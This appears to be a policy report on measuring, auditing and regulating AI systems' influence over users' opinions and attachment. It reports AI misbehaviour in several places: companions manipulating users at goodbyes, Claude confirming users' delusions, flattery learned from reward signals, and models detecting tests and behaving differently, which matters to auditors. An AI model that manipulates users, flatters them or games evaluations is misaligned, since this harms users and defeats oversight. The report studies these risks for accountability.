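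How deeply people rely on an AI system may affect how much they change and how far its provider could influence them if it tried. This reliance is hard to measure. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction, and that involvement with chatbots varies widely. A graded scale therefore fits the evidence better than a count of "attached" users.

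User counts don't measure the depth of a relationship, and hours of use are an unreliable guide to it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Participants' prior daily time with AI did not predict how much they benefited, but the age of their ChatGPT account did. Someone who has used ChatGPT briefly every day for three years may have built more of their life around it than a newcomer who uses it for two hours a day.

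*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that total time spent using ChatGPT predicted emotional engagement with it better than any other factor examined. But people's opinions may stay the same after an emotional conversation or change after a dry one.

People's stated reasons for using AI can also be misleading. *你会和AI掏心掏肺吗？* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Stanford survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom shared their full chat logs. Fewer than 12% of those surveyed named companionship as their main reason for using it. Yet more than half described the chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", and over 80% of the shared logs contained attempts to get emotional or social support.

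### A concentration index

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. Suppose four apps receive 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time that people spend in intimate conversation with AI. (These shares are invented, since providers do not publish the real ones.) The index is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large suppliers that would be just as concentrated, which is about 2.4 here. The answer changes if the second and third apps run the first company's model, or if one company owns the two smallest apps:

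| What one counts | Shares | Index | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Models, if the three largest apps share one | 90%, 10% | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Owners, if one company owns the two smallest apps | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.44 | 2.3 |

The right unit to count is the app when the influence comes from a system prompt, the model when it comes from habits learned in training, and the owner when it comes from pressure by an investor or a government.

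Even separate models may lean the same way, as *DeliberationBench* suggested. To account for this, one can add to the index, for each pair of apps, twice the product of their shares multiplied by the correlation between their models' tilts. A correlation of 1 has the same effect as sharing a model. If the correlation were 0.5 for every pair, the index for the four apps would rise from 0.42 to 0.71, equivalent to about 1.4 equal suppliers.

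The index also depends on what counts as the market. If AI accounted for 5% of all intimate conversation and the rest were spread among millions of friends and relatives, the four apps would give the whole market an index of about 0.001. If AI's share rose to half, the index would be about 0.1, the same as for nine or ten equal-sized suppliers. A high index among AI products is therefore weak evidence of concentration across society until someone measures how much intimate conversation has moved to AI.

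### Experiments and the samples they need

A provider could measure its own influence with a randomised holdout. It would withhold an update, or a feature such as memory, from a random group of users and survey everyone's opinions some months later. This would test real users in relationships they had chosen, which outside researchers could not easily do.

A holdout only compares two versions of a product, though. If both versions lean the same way on a tax, the comparison will show no effect. People in the holdout group also talk to friends who have the update, which makes the measured difference too small. Phang and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, believe that users should know about and opt into any experiment on their emotional well-being, but users who opt in may not be typical.

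The effects worth detecting can also be very small. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 0.5² ≈ 39,000

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the shift would quadruple the sample.

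OpenAI would need about one in 15,000 of ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion weekly users to make up the 78,000 people in the two groups. The same study would be very expensive for outsiders. OpenAI and MIT paid $100 to each person who completed their month-long trial, and paying 78,000 people at that rate would cost $7.8 million. Only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished, so outsiders might have to recruit about 200,000.

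Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking for people's opinions beforehand. If the earlier answers correlated at 0.8 with the later ones, about 14,000 people per group would be enough. Knowing which users are most affected would help even more. An average shift of 0.5 points could come from a 5-point shift among a tenth of users, and a study of that tenth alone would need only about 390 people per group. But the provider could identify those users much more easily than outsiders could.

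With groups the size of Zhao and colleagues', a single comparison of opinions could reliably detect only shifts of about 5.6 points or more on this scale. They were able to detect a smaller effect on loneliness, equivalent to 2.5 points, partly because they surveyed the same people repeatedly. Their participants also met more people in person, although 84% had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

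This is stronger evidence that AI displaces human contact than the earlier trials without an AI-free group provided, and it covers people who use AI mostly for practical tasks. The sample probably excludes the most attached users, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The software blocked more than thirty assistants, so the result applies to AI as a whole and not to any one provider. With a much larger sample, the same design could measure AI's effect on political opinions.

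### Panels and model updates

Outside researchers can also survey a panel of users repeatedly without controlling what they do. *Living with AI Companions* reports one such panel, in which 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots by the follow-up. A panel can show whether heavier use came before a change in someone's life, but not whether something else, such as a divorce or a new job, caused both.

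A model update is closer to an experiment, because it changes the AI for many people at once for reasons unrelated to their lives. Suppose that in the month after a ChatGPT update, support for a policy rises 2 points among ChatGPT users and 1.5 points among Claude users. The estimated effect of the update is 0.5 points, assuming support would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, one group followed a news story more closely.

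A survey just after an update may measure users' grief at the change as well as persuasion. Boles's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) is about this grief. Researchers also need answers from before the update, and since a provider may not announce the change, they have to survey people continuously.

### What providers have found in conversation logs

The largest source of data is the conversations themselves, which providers hold. OpenAI had not studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it worked with MIT in late 2024, according to a New York Times article reproduced by the MIT Media Lab. Phang and colleagues applied 25 classifiers to more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. Each classifier was a question put to a language model, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name.

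The researchers followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode who wrote or spoke mostly in English. For most classifiers, a majority of these users had few or no conversations that triggered the classifier. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide the people whose relationship with ChatGPT is closest. Users who said in a survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers capture something real.

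The accompanying trial randomly assigned 981 people to text or to one of two voice personalities, and to different kinds of topic. After four weeks they were less lonely on average but also socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT the most were lonelier and socialised less than the others. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the required five minutes a day, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Phang and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no comparison group that didn't use AI.

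Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) searched about 4.5 million conversations for personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of unhealthy attachment, such as neglecting other relationships. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for people asking what they should do in their own lives.

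*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring influence. It examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest from none to severe.

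| Study | What the classifiers looked for | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Emotional or personal exchanges | 2.9% of conversations |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% of conversations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 6% of users' sampled conversations |
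| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |

In the severe cases of distorted belief, Claude typically confirmed what the user already suspected, for example that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. In other conversations, users asked Claude to write their messages to a partner and appeared to send them word for word. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

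The classifiers have weaknesses. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one, and the headline figure depends on telling them apart. The classifiers also raise many false alarms when the events they look for are rare, as OpenAI points out. If one conversation in a thousand were worrying, a classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag 900 conversations correctly and 999 wrongly in every million.

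Sharma and colleagues also judged each conversation separately. An AI companion that raised a man's quarrel with his brother every evening for a year might never produce a single conversation that looked worrying. OpenAI describes similar difficulty detecting risks of self-harm and violence, because the signs can be spread over many messages. Researchers also can't tell from logs what would have happened without the AI. A user may have believed in the stalking before opening Claude, and might have found someone else to confirm it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers cannot use transcripts to answer the question "did Claude change anyone's mind, and who would they have asked instead?"

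User ratings cannot replace such a comparison. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share of worrying conversations in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

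Outsiders can study smaller collections of chats that users donate. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looked for signs of emotional overreliance in transcripts of conversations with AI companions. It found 27 instances of distress about attachment to the AI, all in two transcripts, so counting messages would make this distress look far more widespread than counting people. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the chat may have been more likely to become romantic.

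### From a small rate to a number of people

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 0.03% would be about 750,000 messages a day. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

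These numbers matter a great deal for the people concerned, but they do not imply a large shift in public opinion. If ChatGPT moved the opinions of 1.2 million highly attached users by 10 points in the same direction, the average among 800 million users would move by only 0.015 points. A slight bias in ordinary answers could move the average much more without triggering any of these classifiers.

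The same behaviour can also look common when researchers count people and rare when they count conversations. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Anthropic's 2.9% is a share of conversations, so both figures could be right. If a third of users had one emotional conversation in every eleven, about 3% of all conversations would be emotional. The two studies also cover different products and use different definitions.

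### Benchmarks of model behaviour

A benchmark gives every model the same prompts and scores the replies. It is much cheaper than a trial, and outsiders can use it to compare models from different companies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for manipulative behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and trying to keep the user talking. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts based on psychological theory and users' own accounts of AI companionship. All four models tested with *INTIMA* encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries, though models from different companies differed in which boundaries they kept.

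Warmth is easy to mistake for support, so *CompanionBench* (2026) uses interactive conversations in Chinese and English to test whether a model challenges someone, or waits before offering a solution, when appropriate. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

A score can also depend heavily on the test. On OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, GPT-5 improved from 0.507 to 0.976 between August and October 2025, which means failures fell by about 95%. In real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that failures fell by about 80%. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies. The baselines differ, and OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its test, so no single figure is correct for every purpose. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of their judgments about mental health, emotional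 reliance and suicide.

Benchmarks measure how a model behaves rather than how much it influences users. Kirk and colleagues came closest to connecting the two. Attachment in their trial peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a lower benchmark score would not always mean less attachment. No comparable trial shows how much a model with a given score on *DarkBench* or *INTIMA* changes users' opinions.

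## How outsiders could audit the influence

A provider can ignore a poor benchmark score, but failing an audit has consequences. An auditor is someone other than the provider who checks the system against a stated standard, with enough access to find a breach. Outsiders already have some access to AI companions and assistants, but they have no agreed standard for social influence, and a bad result often leads only to bad publicity.

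### What the standard could be

An auditor could start with four rules. The system should never promote a view or a product for reasons the provider hides from users. It should treat political sides equally. It should not exploit attachment, for example by pleading with someone who is trying to leave. The provider should announce any change to a companion's persona.

The rule about attachment is the easiest to apply because auditors can count manipulative replies to goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did. They found none from Flourish, which shows that a companion can follow the rule. The rule about personas needs a threshold, because every update changes something. A covert agenda is the hardest to find, since the evidence may be in training records that only the provider has.

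In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google DeepMind researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a broader standard of competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous behaviors" for AI systems that shape what people know. An auditor would have to turn each of these into a test. A competent assistant could answer every question accurately and still influence people through the subjects it raises.

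Equal treatment is hard to define even for a single question. Suppose a user asks whether voters should have to show photo identification. Polls find that most Americans favour the requirement. Opponents can point out that proven cases of someone voting under another person's name are rare, and supporters can cite some large studies that found little effect on turnout.

| Meaning of "neutral" | What the system would do | Main difficulty |
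|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Give each side the same number of arguments | A weak argument gets as much room as a strong one |
| Following the evidence | Explain that impersonation is rare and effects on turnout seem small | People also disagree about how much inconvenience is acceptable |
| Matching the public | Lean towards requiring identification | The majority's view gets an extra push |
| Declining to answer | Give no arguments | The user misses useful facts |
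| Equal effect | Leave average opinion where it was | Accurate facts may favour one side |

A system could meet any one of these definitions and fail the others. Another definition could be based on the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, by comparing the system's effect with what citizens conclude after hearing both sides, but such polls exist for few questions. The provider could state which definition it uses, so the auditor wouldn't have to choose one. The auditor could then test whether the system keeps to that definition with users of every party and from one version to the next.

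### Test accounts and repeated questions

De Freitas and colleagues used test accounts in their study of goodbyes, but each chat was short. To test a relationship, an auditor might open 200 accounts on one app and give every fictional user the same life story, except that half vote for the left and half for the right. A language model could play each user from a script for ten minutes a day over six months. Every month, each user would ask the same question about voter identification.

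An auditor could set up test accounts, half expressing one political view and half another, and compare the system's answers. If the answers to both halves leaned the same way, the system would have a common tilt, but if they repeated each half's politics back to it, the system would be flattering its users. The audit would take 6,000 hours of conversation, which would be impractical to do by hand, but the provider's terms may forbid automated accounts, and the provider could then close them.

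Memory complicates the comparison. The companion's replies would differ between accounts from the first day, so the software would save different notes for each, and after six months the auditor would in effect be testing 200 different companions. Comparing averages for the two halves handles some of this variation, but a real user's companion might still behave in a way that no test account had encountered.

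Asking successive versions of a model the same questions costs much less. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the June version was less willing to answer opinion surveys. In a larger example, Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on warmth rather than politics.

A model's answers to the same question vary, so an auditor has to ask it many times. Suppose 50% of one version's answers support a policy and 56% of the next version's do. The auditor needs about 1,100 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A trial would need far more people to detect a half-point shift in public opinion. An auditor who tracked 100 questions at the 5% level would expect about five false alarms even if nothing had changed, and would need to retest any question that showed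 a change.

Auditors often test models through the interface companies offer to software developers. That interface may lack the system prompt and memory used in the consumer app, so auditors also have to test in the app itself.

A system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly in the laboratory because their software detected emissions tests, and researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. A provider could recognise an auditor's accounts and give them a better version of the system. A model might also detect the test without anyone intending it to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons why outsiders need to do more than test a finished model. For social influence, the equivalent of a road test would be to compare conversations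 from the test accounts with those of real users.

### Published prompts, platform data and donated chats

xAI's published system prompts let Tsirtsis and colleagues trace Grok's tilt on abortion, but outsiders still have to trust that the published text is the one in use. A provider could make this easier to check by publishing a digital fingerprint of every prompt, a short code calculated from its text, at the moment the prompt takes effect. An auditor who later saw the company's records could recalculate the codes and detect any prompt that someone had altered afterwards. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the text in the meantime, so this would also work for prompts that a company wanted to keep confidential.

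The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platforms' internal data. This route covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator and explains how the data would help study a systemic risk, such as harm to elections. The regulator checks the researcher's independence, funding and data security, then sends the company a request. The company can ask for changes to the request if it lacks the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

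In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data. But lawmakers designed these rules for search engines and for services where people publish to one another, so they fit Grok's public replies on X much better than a private conversation with an AI companion. Replika probably also has too few users in the EU for them to apply.

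Users can donate their own conversations without waiting for a regulator or the provider, and European data protection law entitles them to a copy of their personal data. Only about a fifth of the Character.AI users in the Stanford survey shared their full chat logs. The others may have had more to hide or less patience with the process, so the donated logs may not be representative. Donated chats also contain secrets about relatives, colleagues and former partners who never agreed to take part.

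### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator, who works inside a company while employed elsewhere, could examine what test accounts cannot reach, such as the reward signals that made GPT-4o more flattering. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were getting "employee-like access" to the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

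METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls within them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, as Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

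In November 2026, METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not only the categories announced in October. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

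The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report, because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An audit of social influence could run into the same problem, since how a company rewards its model's replies is also a commercial secret.

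OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is narrower:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
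| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training, and the systems that monitor models | Independent, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on rewards | One report; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models are barred |

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions on what they may publish. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

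Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's staff accept no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI approves who takes part and pays for the computing. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the company's managers will see them.

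OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says explicitly that its own access does not amount to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

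None of these arrangements, at Anthropic or OpenAI, has social influence as its stated subject. Transluce comes closest because it will examine tests for manipulation. Yet a model could pass a manipulation test and still shift millions of opinions through accurate but selective answers. Earlier outside testing had similar priorities, with OpenAI's examples for GPT-5 being long-running autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory biology and cyberattacks. The focus on loss of control is understandable after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. But with the same kind of access, an evaluator could audit influence by inspecting the reward signals, asking whether the company had measured changes in users' political opinions, and requesting a randomised holdout if it had not.

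Both companies also chose their evaluators. In September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

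METR's right to publish without a veto partly answers this criticism. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help, including with evaluators' funding and independence.

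### Auditing without reading people's conversations

The conversations most useful for auditing influence are often the ones users would least want a stranger to read. Someone who has told only an AI companion about an affair has good reason to object to an audit, even one meant to protect her. The sale of Character.AI's chats has shown how little control users may have over their conversations once a company holds them.

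One way to audit this influence is to let outside researchers ask questions about many conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic has tried this by letting METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford study Claude's usage through a tool called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The researchers chose their own questions, and Anthropic released the aggregate results so that others could check the analysis.

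However, Anthropic kept control of the data. According to Anthropic's appendix to the pilot, its Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share. The company also reviewed the write-ups and asked for some corrections to descriptions of its tool, but left the findings and conclusions to the researchers. This is reasonable for a research partnership, but an auditor looking for a covert agenda could not let the provider decide which data to release.

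Even totals can expose someone. A researcher could ask how many users in a village had discussed divorce, then ask again with one person left out, and the difference would reveal whether she had. A technique called differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer:

reported count = true count + noise

Differential privacy protects individual users by adding random noise to a count. If each user can change the count by at most one, a common version uses noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the noise is typically about 14 people, which would hardly affect a count of 50,000 users whose assistant had raised a tax policy but would make a count of 12 unusable. The method is therefore much better for auditing slight influence across a population than for auditing rare, intense relationships, for which donated chats may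 be the only source. The audit tool must also limit the number of questions, because averaging 100 answers to the same question would cut the noise to about 1.4 people.

The auditor still has to trust that the provider's tool searches all the conversations and sorts them correctly. Test accounts could also help check this. If 1,000 of them mentioned a town that doesn't exist, a query about that town should count about 1,000 conversations. A much lower count would mean that the tool had missed conversations or that the provider had left them out.

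## Laws, company rules and proposals that would limit the influence

An audit limits a provider's influence only if the provider has to act on the result, which usually requires a law. By December 2026, several American states and China had laws specifically on AI companions, and two broader European laws covered some of the same issues. Most of these rules protect children, direct suicidal users to help, or make sure people know they are talking to AI. Few address the effect of one company's system on millions of people at once.

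A rule can restrict how many people a system reaches, how attached they become, how it persuades them, whether it influences them all in the same direction, who can change it, or how hard it is to leave. Limiting one of these does not limit the others. For example, a law that made every AI companion less clingy would not stop an assistant from slanting all its answers about taxes.

### American laws

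New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. According to Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026), it covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask about the user's emotions unprompted, and sustain a conversation about personal matters. An assistant that never brings up feelings on its own could therefore fall outside the law, even if a user confides in it every night.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), is also in force and is broader. It covers any system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, since many people also use it for companionship.

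Under SB 243, the operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a protocol for suicidal users that refers them to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to keep sexual content from them and remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

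The California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 243* (2025), states that the bill is meant to address "emotional manipulation risks", but the statute contains no general rule against manipulation. An AI companion could plead with an adult not to leave, or praise the same political candidate every evening, without violating the statute.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to disclose that the system is AI and to respond to signs of suicidal intent. Ten have extra protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional dependence. For example, Washington's law will restrict companions from asking minors to spend money on things "framed as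 necessary to maintain the relationship" (IAPP, *A view from DC*).

New York's second companion law goes further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and from 1 January 2027 it will prohibit a dozen features for users under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include claiming a relationship with the user, presenting statements as the AI's personal opinions, making emotional appeals and flattering the user. Such techniques can influence someone on any subject, so this law addresses persuasion more directly than any other American law. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general will be able to seek damages, the closure of a chatbot or the destruction of its data.

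The law's breadth also makes it hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. If a homework assistant tells a 15-year-old that her essay is excellent, the provider may have to show that the praise was deserved. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface, including tutoring software and coding assistants. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must also verify users' ages and then delete the data. To identify minors, providers have to check adults too.

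California also passed a stricter law in September. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it limits minors' time with chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. Levy adds that California will require developers to undergo an independent audit of their compliance with rules on risks to children. This gives outsiders a legal role in checking these systems, but the audit will not cover shifts in opinion.

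Congress has not passed a comparable law. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies that let minors use companions that produce sexual content, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). A committee sent an amended version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) to the full Senate in May 2026. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one AI bill as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

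Bills still pending in the states have similar priorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and sorts their provisions into 19 kinds, including advertising restrictions, independent audits, and limits on designs that maximise engagement. None of the 19 is about the number of users, political persuasion or the right to move a companion to another service. Individual bills may still contain such clauses, but evidently too few do to need a category.

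### China's user thresholds

China's rules for "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover AI that imitates a person's character and provides continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and systems that answer factual questions. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members.

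Many of the Chinese provisions also protect adults, unlike most of the American ones. Providers may not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted. They may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. They must let users leave without trying to prolong the conversation, which rules out the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on five companion apps.

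The duties also depend partly on size. A provider must submit a safety assessment before it launches a service, after a major technical change, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The December 2025 draft, published by Huanqiu, had the same two thresholds. The lower threshold equals about one in 14,000 people in China, so it applies to quite small services.

An assessment under this law covers the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, the training data, and the provider's response to emergencies. None of these items measures whether users' opinions have shifted, so a provider can pass without knowing anything about its influence on users as a group.

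A separate Chinese rule on ethical review requires a second review by experts for three kinds of high-risk AI, including algorithms capable of guiding public thinking, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). Companies can skip the second review if they have already registered the algorithm under other rules and that registration included an ethical review.

The draft text on companions let users delete their chat history, and the final version also lets them copy it. But the draft would have stopped providers from training models on any conversations without separate consent, while the final version protects only the sensitive personal information in them.

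The maximum fine in China is low, at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). In California, 31 injured users could together win more than that at the statutory minimum. Chinese authorities can punish a provider more severely by stopping it from registering new users or ordering it to close the service.

### European rules on manipulation and elections

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

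The ban protects adults as well as children and applies to assistants as well as companions. It might apply if a companion used invented figures to talk someone into a ruinous investment. It would probably not apply if an assistant shifted millions of people's opinions of a tax by half a point by choosing which true facts to mention, because a regulator would struggle to show either deception or significant harm to anyone. Kuhn, in *Artificial empathy*, likewise expects the Act to cover blatant manipulation but almost nothing else about AI companions.

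The Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating influence over a whole population. A platform or search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large must assess every year whether its service endangers elections or public debate, reduce the risks it finds, and pay for an independent audit. These duties could suit a large AI provider well, but like the Act's data access rules, they fit private conversations poorly. They apply more easily to an assistant's web search.

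Sorting the rules by what they limit shows where the gaps are:

| What the rule limits | Closest existing law | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | None sets a maximum; China and the EU add duties above a certain size | Caps on market share |
| Depth of attachment | China's ban on designing for dependence; New York's ban on claimed relationships, for minors from January | Commitment calibration |
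| Persuasion | The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | Duties of loyalty; bans on paid or political persuasion |
| Common direction | The Digital Services Act's risk assessments; China's ethical review | Many local systems |
| Control | China's assessment after major changes | Separation of commercial interests |
| Difficulty of leaving | China's rules on exit and copying chats | Notice, opt-out and data portability |

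### What providers promise

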